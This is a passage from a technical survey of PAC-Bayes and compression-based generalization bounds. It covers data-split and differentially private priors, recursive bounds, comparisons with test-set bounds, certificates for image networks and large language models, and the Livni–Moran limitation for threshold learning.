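A prior can get much closer to the posterior if part of the data trains it. The analyst divides the sample into S₁ and S₂, trains the prior on S₁, and computes the bound on S₂. Clerico, Deligiannidis and Doucet (2021), in *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes*, write the kl form for this case. With n₂ examples in S₂,

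kl( L̂₂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P₁) + ln(2√n₂/δ) ) / n₂

where P₁ is the prior trained on S₁ and L̂₂(Q) is the average error on S₂ alone. The bound is valid because P₁ does not depend on S₂. The posterior may depend on both parts.

Only the examples in S₂ count towards n. Suppose a generic prior is 5,000 nats from the posterior and the sample has 60,000 examples. The square-root form then has a width of 0.204 at δ = 0.05. If half of the examples are used to train the prior and the divergence falls to 100 nats, the width is 0.043. If the divergence falls only to 2,600 nats, the width is 0.209, slightly worse than without the split. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Recursive PAC-Bayes* that Ambroladze and colleagues, who proposed the method, noticed that it does not always help.

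For neural networks, learning the prior from part of the data usually tightens the bound. Dziugaite and colleagues considered Gaussian posteriors centred on the weights learned by stochastic gradient descent, and approximated the best prior that depends on part of the data. They estimated this prior with and without extra held-out images, and the extra images made little difference when there was enough data. Their bound for MNIST was 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound.

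In *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020), Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues trained both the prior and the posterior as networks with Gaussian weights, using objectives derived from PAC-Bayes bounds. With half of the MNIST images used for the prior, they certified an error rate of at most 2.8% for a fully connected network and 1.55% for a convolutional one. On CIFAR-10, with 70% of the data used for the prior, they certified an error rate of at most 16.7% for a 15-layer network. An earlier paper from the same line of work, *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), mentioned initial CIFAR-10 certificates three times as large as the test error.

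The 2025 limits of 31.5% and 73.8% from García-Pérez and colleagues are for priors chosen without any data. This is a harder problem, so their results do not replace these certificates. Comparing them with the split-data results shows how much of the tightness came from training the prior.

### Using the whole sample at a stated cost

The data don't need to be split if the prior depends only weakly on each example. In *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018), Dziugaite and Roy use the whole sample to choose the prior through a randomized procedure that is ε-differentially private, meaning that replacing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). Such a prior behaves almost as if it depended only on the data distribution, which PAC-Bayes bounds allow.

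All n examples count, but the right side of the kl form becomes

( KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√n/δ) ) / n + ε²/2 + ε √( ln(4/δ) / (2n) )

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the two terms in ε loosen the bound as much as 6.6 nats of divergence would when ε = 0.01, about 340 nats when ε = 0.1, and more than 30,000 when ε = 1. The analyst therefore needs a small ε, but a procedure with a small ε has to add so much randomness that the prior may end up far from the best networks.

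In *PAC-Bayes Learning Bounds for Sample-Dependent Priors*, Awasthi, Kale and colleagues (2020) study priors that are a deterministic function of the sample. They call such a prior stable if replacing one example changes the logarithm of any hypothesis's prior weight by at most ε. One such prior is proportional to P(h) exp(−λL̂(h)), where P is a prior chosen without the data and L̂(h) is the training error of h. With n training examples, replacing one changes each training error by at most 1/n, so ε is at most 2λ/n. For λ = 30 and n = 60,000, this bound is 0.001.

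In their basic theorem, ε is added to KL(Q‖P)/n under the square root. In this example, it loosens the bound as much as 60 nats of KL divergence would, up to a constant factor. A refined theorem replaces ε under the root with terms of order ε² and ε/√n, up to logarithms. However, it assumes that every hypothesis has at least some minimum prior weight, and it includes the Rademacher complexity of the class, which a pure PAC-Bayes bound avoids. Awasthi and colleagues also cover priors that are not stable. The penalty is then the logarithm of the number of fixed distributions needed to approximate every prior that the procedure could produce from half of a double-sized sample.

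### Updating the prior in stages

Splitting the data also discards information about how good the prior is. The formula is the same whether the prior was trained on 100 examples or 30,000. If an analyst repeats the process, using each posterior as the next prior, the final bound depends only on the size of the last batch.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by dividing the risk of the posterior into two parts:

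L(Q) = [ L(Q) − γ L(P) ] + γ L(P)

Here P is the prior trained on the first batch, L(P) is its average risk, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst fixes without looking at the later data. The last term is the risk of a randomized predictor, so an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound applies to it, with P as the posterior and an untrained distribution P₀ as the prior. Since a posterior may depend on any of the data, this bound can use all n examples. The bound on the excess loss, the part in brackets, needs a prior that is independent of the examples used, so it can use only examples outside the first batch. With more than two batches, the analyst applies the same decomposition to L(P).

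In their longest experiment, Wu and colleagues divided 60,000 images into eight batches, the smallest with 469 images and the largest with 30,000, and set γ to 1/2. Each stage computes its bound from the examples in the current batch and all later ones. On MNIST, the last stage's bound on the excess loss is 7.4%, and adding half of the previous stage's bound of 16.6% gives a total of about 16%. The first stage's bound of 61% is halved seven times, so it contributes less than half a percentage point to that total.

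The drawback is that δ has to cover all the stages, which adds ln 8 = 2.1 nats to each one. The excess loss also takes four values instead of two, so Wu and colleagues write it as a sum of three binary quantities and apply the kl form to each.

| Method | Test error, MNIST | Bound, MNIST | Bound, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained prior, all data in the bound | 33.5% | 45.7% | 46.4% |
| Prior trained on half the data | 37.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% |
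| Same, with an excess loss relative to one fixed network | 15.1% | 19.2% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, two stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, eight stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 24.2% |

Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing. The recursive method with eight stages has the lowest bound on both datasets, but all the networks in this experiment are weak by MNIST standards. The ordinary split-data method reached a bound of 40.8% here, whereas Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reached 2.8% with the same kind of split. The results are good evidence that recursion helps under a given training procedure, but they do not show that it would improve on the best split-data certificates.

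### What a test set would guarantee

An analyst who can set data aside to learn a prior could instead train a predictor on one part of the data and test it on the rest. For the zero-one loss, the sharpest test-set bound is the binomial-tail bound. If a fixed predictor makes k errors on m test examples, this bound is the largest error rate at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. The Chernoff bound, kl(L̂‖L) ≤ ln(1/δ)/m, is simpler but looser.

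With one error on 18 examples and δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the true error rate is 20% using the binomial tail and 24% using the Chernoff bound. The kl form of PAC-Bayes gives 35%, even when the posterior equals the prior and the divergence is zero. The difference between 24% and 35% comes entirely from the ln(2√n) term, which matters much more with 18 examples than with 10,000.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, asked whether a better PAC-Bayes bound could close this gap. They considered every bound that the standard proof can produce by replacing kl with another convex function of the two error rates. On average over samples, none can be tighter than the kl form with ln(2√n) removed. When the posterior equals the prior, that expression is the Chernoff bound, so the standard proof can at best match that bound and cannot match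 the binomial tail. It is still unknown whether some convex function always reaches the limit.

The posterior normally does move, so Foong and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used samples of 30 and 60 examples, because withholding test data hurts most when data are scarce. The tasks were artificial, with one input and two classes. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to turn a sample into a prior and a posterior, aiming for the smallest average bound. They trained another network to find the best predictor for a test-set bound. This gave each method a much better chance than it would have in practice, where 80,000 similar tasks are not available for training.

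When 40% of the examples were used to learn the prior, Catoni's bound was slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound. The binomial-tail test-set bound, with 40% of the examples for training and 60% for testing, was the tightest of all. But the predictor trained on that 40% had about twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes predictor.

Catoni's bound also did better than the kl form in this experiment, because its parameter could adapt to the tasks. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) found that a generalized version of Catoni's bound was the tightest of several PAC-Bayes bounds for language models used in safety oversight. Bounds based on Hoeffding's inequality were looser by about 1.5 percentage points on average, and two other forms by about 6.9 points.

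### Is a split-data certificate a test of the prior?

Picard-Weibel and colleagues argue that the impressive certificates for image classifiers are mostly test-set bounds in effect. In a split-data bound, the prior is centred on a network trained only on S₁, so the analyst could use S₂ as a test set for that network and skip the posterior. They calculated the guarantee this would have given in fourteen published experiments, using the network's test error and the number of examples in the PAC-Bayes bound. The table shows six of them.

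| Experiment | PAC-Bayes certificate | Test-set bound on the prior | Test error behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers, half the data for the prior | 29.0% | 25.8% | 25.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers, 70% for the prior | 16.7% | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Spambase (e-mail) | 14.0% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| Electricity (prices) | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

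The test-set bound was tighter in thirteen cases, with Electricity the only exception. Picard-Weibel and colleagues used the Chernoff bound, and the binomial tail would have been slightly tighter. The comparison favours the test set in one respect, because the test-set bound applies to a single network, while the certificate covers a network with random weights, which may make more errors.

These certificates are tight partly because the priors are narrow. A narrow Gaussian around a good network has a low average error, but even small changes to the weights greatly increase the divergence, so the posterior stays close to the prior. For the convolutional MNIST network, a posterior equal to the prior would have had a certificate of about 1.3% if it were as accurate as the prior's central network. García-Pérez and colleagues left split-data priors out of their own work for this reason. They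 argue that on CIFAR-10 the method is just a more complicated train-test split, because the divergence is negligible and the posterior performs no better than the prior.

The argument also explains why the divergence in such experiments does not grow with the size of the network. Larger networks trained on S₁ already make fewer errors on S₂, so moving the posterior away from the prior can reduce the error less. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that these certificates confirm that a network generalizes but do not explain why. An explanation would have to cover the training on S₁, which the bound does not analyze.

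### When training on all the data helps

In favor of the method, Dziugaite and colleagues stress that a split-data posterior learns from every example, while a network tested on held-out data learns only from S₁. This describes the procedure correctly, but whether it helps depends on how much the posterior learns from S₂.

A posterior gets a tighter certificate than the prior only if its lower error rate outweighs the divergence term in its bound. Suppose S₂ has 30,000 examples, the prior has an error rate of 2%, and δ = 0.05. A Chernoff test of the prior gives an upper limit of 2.2%. To match that limit, a posterior with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the prior has to lower the error rate to about 1.7%, and one with a divergence of 100 nats has to lower it to about 1.1%. A network that already performs well after 30,000 images rarely improves that much with another 30,000. In the recursive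 experiment on MNIST, the last 30,000 images lowered the test error only from 9.9% to 9.7%.

Earlier in the same experiment, by contrast, the second batch of just 469 images helped lower the test error from 53% to 21.5%. The posterior can also improve greatly on a prior that is poor on average but gives substantial weight to a good predictor. In the earlier example of two predictors, the certificate is 6.2%, whereas a test of the prior could not improve on the prior's average error of 25%.

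The reply is therefore strongest when data are scarce or the prior is still far from the best predictor. In the small-sample experiment of Foong and colleagues, for example, using all 30 examples roughly halved the error rate. Even there, the binomial tail gave the tighter guarantee, so the advantage was a more accurate predictor.

After testing a network, one can retrain it on all the data. The retrained network will often be better, but the test-set bound applies only to the network that was tested. A PAC-Bayes certificate covers the final randomized predictor, even though that predictor may have learned from the examples used to compute the bound.

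## Bounds for large networks and language models from short descriptions

Most of the tight bounds for neural networks come from priors trained on part of the data. An analyst can also build a useful prior without data by choosing a file format in advance and giving more weight to networks that fit in smaller files.

### How a code becomes a prior

A code is prefix-free if no code word is the beginning of another. Imagine flipping a fair coin and writing down 0s and 1s until the string matches a code word. The chance of stopping at a particular word of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). No sequence of flips can stop at two different words, so these chances add up to at most 1, and they can serve as the weights P(h) in the Occam bound. The bound then becomes

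L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √( (ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

where ℓ(h) is the length of its code word in bits.

Ordinary files do not mark their own end, so a valid code must also include the file's length. Wilson allows 2 ln C nats for this, where C is the file's size in bits. For a 43,000-bit file, that is 21 nats, compared with about 30,000 for the contents. Wilson states the prior in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs h. Nobody can compute that length in general, but any actual file that encodes h gives an upper limit on it.

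To get a certificate, the analyst trains a network by any method, compresses it, and measures the compressed version's training error and file size. The certificate covers a single network with fixed weights, so the learner does not have to randomize.

### A budget in bytes

Suppose there are 60,000 training examples and the gap must be at most 0.5. Then ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ) can be at most 2 × 60,000 × 0.25 = 30,000 nats. Ignoring the δ term, which is only 3 nats at δ = 0.05, this allows a file of about 43,300 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes. The allowed size is proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 allows 216 bytes and a gap of 0.05 allows 54. The bound for zero training error allows larger files at low error rates. It limits the risk to 10% if the network makes no training errors and fits in about 1.1 kilobytes.

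A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 4 megabytes, which is 740 times the budget for a gap of 0.5. Quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, shrinks the file but not enough to meet that budget. With 16 values, each weight takes 4 bits and the file is still 500 kilobytes. Even at one bit per weight, the width is 2.4.

The file therefore has to contain fewer numbers than the network has weights. One way to achieve this is to train in a low-dimensional subspace. A random seed generates the starting weights θ₀ and a matrix A with a million rows and, say, 1,000 columns. The network's weights are

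θ = θ₀ + A w

and training adjusts only the 1,000 coordinates of w. Anyone with the seed can regenerate θ₀ and A, so the file needs to contain only w. At 4 bits per coordinate it takes up 500 bytes, and the width is 0.15. Fewer coordinates and coarser rounding make the file smaller but usually raise the training error, so the analyst looks for the combination with the lowest total.

### Why the code comes first

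As with any other prior, the analyst has to fix the code before seeing the sample. Otherwise the analyst could assign the trained network the one-bit codeword "0", even if the network had memorized random labels.

The decoder can contain anything that does not come from the sample, such as the architecture, the seed and the rounding rule, or even a network trained on other data. Wilson notes that using such a network has given non-vacuous bounds on new problems. The file has to contain everything the analyst learns from the sample. If the rounding levels depend on the trained weights, for example, the file has to list those levels. Trying 1,000 combinations of subspace size and rounding, or 1,000 random seeds, and keeping the best one adds 10 bits, or 7 nats, to the file.

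### Image networks

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes how Zhou and colleagues (2019) used code length to measure a network's complexity. They reasoned that a network should generalize well if using fewer trained parameters or coarser weights shortens its code without hurting its performance. Their paper gives non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet's 1.28 million training images raise the code-length budget for a gap of 0.5 to about 115 kilobytes. With 1,000 classes, random guessing has an error rate of 99.9%, so even a non-vacuous bound can be very loose.

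Lotfi and colleagues (2022) combined subspace training with quantization levels adapted to the trained weights. Their bound is a PAC-Bayes bound whose posterior puts all its weight on one network, so it is essentially an Occam bound. Their best result for CIFAR-10 was an upper limit of 16.6% on the error rate of a model with millions of parameters, which Wilson cites as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. But that result used a prior trained on part of the images, and the limit without such a prior was much higher. The 16.6% is also almost the same as the 16.7% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues certified with a split-data prior, so it is weak evidence for what a short description can achieve alone.

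### From documents to tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Guessing uniformly from a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens gives a loss of ln V = 10.8 nats per token, so an upper limit on the loss is vacuous if it exceeds 10.8.

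The Occam bound does not apply directly, because this loss can be arbitrarily large and because the tokens in a document depend on one another. Prediction smoothing solves the first problem by mixing the model's probabilities with uniform guessing:

p_smoothed = (1 − α) p + α/V

With α = 0.01, every token gets a probability of at least one in five million, so the loss cannot exceed 15.4 nats. Mixing adds at most 0.01 nats to the loss on any token. The width of the bound is multiplied by the range of the smoothed loss.

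*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Lotfi and colleagues, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. It dealt with the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one independent example. This allows an ordinary Occam bound but makes the sample much smaller. Suppose a training set has 9 billion tokens in documents of 1,000 tokens each. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 nats, the file describing the model can then be at most about 340 kilobytes. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 117 million weights, which take up 58 megabytes even at 4 bits each.

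The researchers met such a budget with a method they call SubLoRA. It writes the change to each large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, so a change to a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix might need 8,000 numbers instead of a million. It then generates those numbers from an even smaller set of coordinates, as in subspace training. The bounds were non-vacuous, but the compressed GPT-2 models wrote ungrammatical text.

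*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) makes the budget far larger by counting tokens instead of documents. For a fixed model, the difference between its loss on a token and its expected loss given all the earlier tokens has mean zero once those earlier tokens are known, however strongly the tokens depend on each other. The running total of these differences is therefore a martingale, and Azuma's inequality bounds it in the same way that Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent terms. Spreading δ over the models according to their code lengths then gives a bound of the usual form, with the number of tokens in place of n. In the example above, the budget grows a thousandfold to about 340 megabytes, so quantization alone is enough.

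Lotfi and colleagues computed bounds for the LLaMA family of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, on a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. Other researchers had already quantized these models to 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight and released them. At 2 bits, the file for the largest model is 17.5 gigabytes. With α = 0.01 and a vocabulary of 32,000, the width is about 3.0 nats at 2 bits and 4.3 nats at 4 bits. Uniform guessing has a loss of 10.4 nats, so a non-vacuous bound is possible at either width. The certificate applies to the quantized, smoothed model, which writes good text, and not to the original full-precision model.

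Because it uses conditional expectations, the bound limits the expected loss when the contexts are kept from training and only the next token is redrawn. It does not cover new documents. If a famous poem is in the training data, redrawing the next word will nearly always give the same word, so a model that has memorized the poem shows almost no gap between training loss and expected loss on it.

Lotfi and colleagues reply that the next token is usually far from determined. They estimated its uncertainty with a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it stays high even hundreds of tokens into a text. They also approximated the quantity in their bound for GPT-2 models of several sizes, and its correlation with average accuracy on other tasks was 97.9%. The quantity is therefore a useful indicator of performance on those tasks, although the theorem gives no guarantee for them. In another experiment,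 compression damaged recall of memorized facts sooner than recognition of structured patterns, which suggests that a compressed model mostly preserves what generalizes.

### Compute-optimal models

For a given amount of computation, developers get the lowest loss by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, derive a tighter martingale bound and apply it to models trained in this proportion. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits per parameter. The complexity per token is

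C = (N/D) b ln 2

plus a negligible term for δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the quantized and smoothed model has an expected loss per token of at most

L̂(h) + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (quantization loss)

Here L̂(h) is the training loss of the original model, and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The last two terms account for the loss added by smoothing and by rounding the weights. In the Azuma bound, the full range of the loss multiplies √C. In this bound, the range multiplies C, and only Σ, which is much smaller, multiplies √C. The kl form is tighter than Hoeffding's inequality at low error rates for a similar reason.

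With 3 bits per parameter, C is about 0.1. Finzi and colleagues estimate that the terms added to the training loss then total about 1.8 nats per token, of which 1.2 comes from C ln V and 0.5 from smoothing. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the upper limit is about 3.8. A loss of 3.8 nats is equivalent to guessing among 45 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for a loss of 2 nats. At the same complexity, the Azuma bound would add about 3.1 nats instead of 1.8.

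Their experiments used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the models' training dataset. All weights were quantized to 4 bits, and the experiments excluded the largest model because it failed to quantize properly. The bound improved with model size, but the two largest added terms, about 2.0 nats together, did not shrink because N/D and b were the same for every model. The improvement came from a lower training loss, a smaller quantization loss and a smaller Σ. According to their fitted curve, Σ fell from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion.

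Finzi and colleagues suspected that assuming a fixed number of bits per parameter overstates the information in larger models. They estimated this information by adding up how far the loss during training exceeded the final loss. The estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger would contain only about ten times as much information. But this calculation does not produce a file from which anyone could rebuild the model, so it does not give a valid certificate.

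### Coding the training process

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a valid code that also takes advantage of this slow growth. The code describes how to train a model instead of listing its weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained student model and a shared random seed. At each step, the student generates a sequence of candidate training batches from its own distribution. The sender also has a teacher model, trained on real text, and uses it to select one candidate so that the selected batch has the same distribution as text generated by the teacher. The sender transmits only the candidate's position in the sequence. The receiver regenerates that batch from the seed, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

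Each message takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits. This number is close to zero when the two models make similar predictions, even if the text is unpredictable. An older method, prequential coding, transmits the real training text and so must encode all of its randomness. For models with 100 million parameters, the new code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token.

Qiu and colleagues put these code lengths into the bound of Finzi and colleagues. With 20 tokens per parameter, the bound tightened as the models grew to a billion parameters, and was tighter than an idealized 4-bit bound that assumed no loss from rounding. For a model of 247 million parameters that reads web text one character at a time, the gap was at most 0.26 nats per character. Guessing uniformly among the 96 characters gives a loss of 4.6 nats per character. A gap this small requires less than half a bit per parameter,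 while 4 bits would give a gap of at least 1.16 nats. This result can't be compared directly with the 1.8 nats per token of Finzi and colleagues, because a token usually contains several characters.

The certificate applies only to the student, so if the teacher is an existing model, only its distilled copy is certified. Qiu and colleagues calculated the code length without producing the messages, because producing them would require the sender to search a number of candidates that grows exponentially with the divergence. The theorem requires only that the code exists, and they show that the actual length should be within about 1% of the calculated one.

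Bounds computed with the same code get worse when a model overfits. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data. After that, the training loss kept falling, but the complexity terms rose faster.

The table compares how these results treat the data and which predictor they cover.

| Result | Kind of bound | What counts as one example | Predictor covered |
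|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, 2019 | PAC-Bayes with code lengths | Image | Compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, 2022 | PAC-Bayes with a single-network posterior | Image | Compressed network |
| Lotfi and colleagues, first language paper | Occam | Document | Heavily compressed GPT-2 |
| Lotfi and colleagues, tokens | Martingale (Azuma) with code-length weights | Token, given its context | Quantized LLaMA |
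| Finzi and colleagues | Martingale with a variance term | Token, given its context | 4-bit Pythia |
| Qiu and colleagues | Same as Finzi and colleagues | Token, given its context | Distilled student |

### Certifying the system in use

An analyst need not compress the model if only a small part of the system depends on the sample. Suppose someone uses 200 labelled examples to choose a prompt for a fixed language model. If the model did not train on those examples, it can be part of the decoder, and the file needs to contain only the prompt. The certificate then covers the system people will use.

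Even so, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) warns that the number of possible prompts can make a bound vacuous when data are scarce and the prior is uninformative. Under a uniform prior, a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a description length of 216 nats, which gives a width of 0.74 with 200 examples. If the prior is a second language model under which the prompt's tokens average 3 nats each, the description length is 60 nats and the width is 0.40.

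*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the original model's risk in another way. It bounds the risk of a simpler predictor that uses at most P concepts from a list of m, then adds the measured difference in loss between the two. The Occam term is at most P ln(em/P) nats, which is about 2,200 for 500 concepts out of 16,000, however many parameters the original model has. The theorem does not correct the measured difference for selection, so the difference must be measured on examples that did not influence the original model.

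### How much a short description explains

Wilson argues from results of this kind that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". Wilson is responding to an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which networks that generalize well on real images could also fit random labels perfectly. They concluded that a measure of complexity cannot explain generalization if it has the same value in both cases. A uniform bound fails this test because its width depends only on the class.

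A bound based on code length can distinguish real labels from random ones. There are 10^60,000 ways to label 60,000 images with ten classes, so a network that fits a typical random labelling needs a file of about 199,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes. The width is then 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that fits the real labels can have a much shorter file. Wilson gives a similar account of double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again as networks grow. In the second fall, larger networks fit the training data about equally well but can compress to smaller files.

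These bounds are a good answer to the claim that no existing theory distinguishes the two cases, but they account less well for the observed performance. With the estimate by Finzi and colleagues, the bound is nearly twice the training loss, and the token bounds don't cover new contexts. The measured gaps of real language models trained for one pass are far smaller than any of these bounds.

A more basic objection is that a short file shows that a network is simple but does not explain why training found a simple network. Finzi and colleagues infer from the shape of the training curve that the model contains little information, but they concede that they cannot explain that shape.

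Ebtekar and colleagues add that any prior can count as a preference for simplicity, because some code gives the shortest codewords to the hypotheses it makes most probable. A short file is still meaningful if the analyst chose the code beforehand. At most 2^43,300 networks fit in 5.4 kilobytes, so together they can match at most one in 2^156,000 of the possible labellings of 60,000 images. If one of them matches the real labels, the code must suit the problem unusually well, though the theorem does not explain why.

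Wilson partly explains why larger models have a stronger preference for simple networks, but still calls the question open. As networks grow, a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data may lie in broad, flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. These settings can be specified less precisely, so they take fewer bits to describe. In experiments that Wilson cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low training loss, and it generalized about as well as networks trained in the usual way. This suggests that the preference comes largely from the architecture and not from the training algorithm.

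Ebtekar and colleagues describe two more specific proposals. Buzaglo and colleagues proved that a disproportionately large part of a wide network's weight space computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so a random search is more likely to find one of these functions. Jacot showed that, under certain assumptions, a particular norm of a network's weights is closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that computes the same function. Nobody has established whether the first result extends to all short programs, or whether the usual training algorithms keep Jacot's norm small.

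## Learning problems where one kind of bound fails

If a bound for a neural network is loose, a better prior or a shorter code might tighten it. But for some learning problems, researchers have proved that every bound of a particular kind stays close to vacuous, even though a learner does well on them.

### Thresholds on a line

PAC-Bayes bounds already fail for the problem of learning the university's pass mark. Suppose that some mark predicts every result correctly, and that the learner chooses any mark that agrees with the results of all n students in the sample. The chosen mark may be too high or too low. In either case, its risk exceeds ε only if no student in the sample has a grade in a certain range that contains at least a share ε of all students. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^n for each direction, so 19 examples are enough to keep the risk at or below 1/4 with 99% confidence.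 The argument works however fine the grading scale is.

The VC bound extends this argument to other classes. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, give its form when some hypothesis in the class is perfect. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with no training errors has a risk of at most

C ( d ln(n/d) + ln(1/δ) ) / n

where C is a constant and d is the VC dimension, which is 1 for thresholds.

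Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, prove that PAC-Bayes bounds based on the KL divergence cannot give such a guarantee. Take any sample size n, any algorithm that turns a sample into a posterior Q, and any number K, however large. Then there is a distribution of examples, which some threshold labels perfectly, with the following property. For every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample,

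KL(Q‖P) > K or L(Q) > 1/4

If the algorithm keeps its risk below 1/4 in 99% of samples, the divergence must therefore exceed K in at least 5% of samples. This holds even if the prior depends on the true distribution, so the oracle prior does not help. The PAC-Bayes theorem remains valid, but when K exceeds 2n, its square-root form is vacuous in those samples.

The theorem is specific to the KL divergence. A bound based on total variation, another measure of the distance between distributions, does cover thresholds.

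### Why the divergence grows

Suppose the learner makes Q uniform over all marks between the highest failing grade and the lowest passing grade in its sample. If the grades are uniformly distributed over some range, this works well, because a uniform prior over that range gives a divergence of only about ln n.

But suppose every grade is a power of ten. If the highest failing grade is 10^a and the lowest passing grade is 10^b, at least 90% of Q lies between 10^(b−1) and 10^b. Q therefore determines b, although b comes from a single example. If b is equally likely to take any of a million values, no prior can give much weight to all million intervals. For at least half of the values, the divergence is more than 11 nats, and every thousandfold increase in the number of values adds about 6 more.

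The learner could instead spread Q evenly over the exponents, which would solve the problem for powers of ten but not for grades of the form 10^(10^j). Livni and Moran prove that every algorithm has the same problem on some set of grades.

The proof adapts a technique from *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018), which derives a similar limitation for learners that protect the privacy of their training examples. The PAC-Bayes case is harder because the bound only has to hold for typical samples. The proof therefore has to find a large divergence in many samples, whereas a single sample is enough to show that a learner violates privacy.

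The proof begins by finding a set of grades on which the algorithm behaves regularly. Ramsey's theorem says that if we colour every group of a given size from a large enough set, using finitely many colours, then all the groups of that size within some large subset have the same colour. In this proof, the colour of a group of grades is a rounded description of what the algorithm does with samples made from them. On the resulting subset, the probability that a rule drawn from Q passes a student depends almost entirely on how many examples have lower grades than the student, and on the order and labels of the examples. Livni and Moran call this property homogeneity.

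The hard distribution draws grades uniformly from this subset and puts the true threshold in the middle. To have low risk, a learner must pass weak students with probability near 0 and strong students with probability near 1. As the grade increases, this probability can change noticeably only when the grade crosses one of the n examples, so it must jump by roughly 1/n or more at one of them.

Now keep all the other examples fixed and move that one example between its neighbours. By homogeneity, the jump moves with it. Q therefore carries information about the example's exact position, which could be any of M equally likely grades. For any prior, with probability at least 1/4 over the position, the divergence is at least a constant times

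(size of the jump)² × ln M / ln ln M

To prove this, Livni and Moran consider several independent draws from Q. For many of the possible positions, they find events that have probability at least 1/2 under these draws but a tiny probability under the same number of draws from the prior, so Q must be far from the prior. Since M grows with the size of the homogeneous subset, a large enough set of possible grades makes the divergence exceed any K.

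### How much this matters

The set of possible grades has to be extraordinarily large. If there are N possible grades, the guaranteed size of the homogeneous subset is found by applying the logarithm n times to N, then dividing by a large number that depends on n. The number of examples needed for a useful PAC-Bayes bound therefore grows at least in proportion to log\* N, the number of times the logarithm must be applied to N to reach 1 or less. For N = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, log\* N is 5. Livni and Moran call this mild dependence on N perhaps the biggest caveat of their result. They leave open whether some algorithm can succeed with close to this minimum number of examples.

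If grades are stored as 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all 2^64 thresholds gives a divergence of at most 44 nats. The square-root form then has a usable width of 0.051 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The bound is much looser for small samples. With 50 examples and no training errors, the kl form limits the risk to 63%, while the direct argument for thresholds limits it to 7%.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result of Livni and Moran to every class of infinite Littlestone dimension. The Littlestone dimension of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner who predicts one label at a time, even if some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels. With N possible grades, the adversary can force about log₂ N mistakes by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. The extension uses a theorem by Shelah, which shows that a class of infinite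 Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long sequences of hypotheses that act like thresholds. Linear separators on continuous inputs have infinite Littlestone dimension, although their VC dimension is finite.

The result also implies that, for thresholds, any algorithm whose PAC-Bayes bound always stays useful must do badly on some distribution where a nearest-neighbour classifier does well. The nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example, so on thresholds it always agrees with its training data and therefore learns quickly.

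### When the learner knows the distribution of inputs

The difficulty disappears if the learner knows how the grades are distributed. It can then choose 20 pass marks in advance, spaced so that 2.5% of students fall below the first, 7.5% below the second, and so on up to 97.5%. Any other pass mark agrees with one of these on at least 97.5% of students. If the learner picks the best of the 20, its divergence from a uniform prior over them is at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, however fine the grading scale is.

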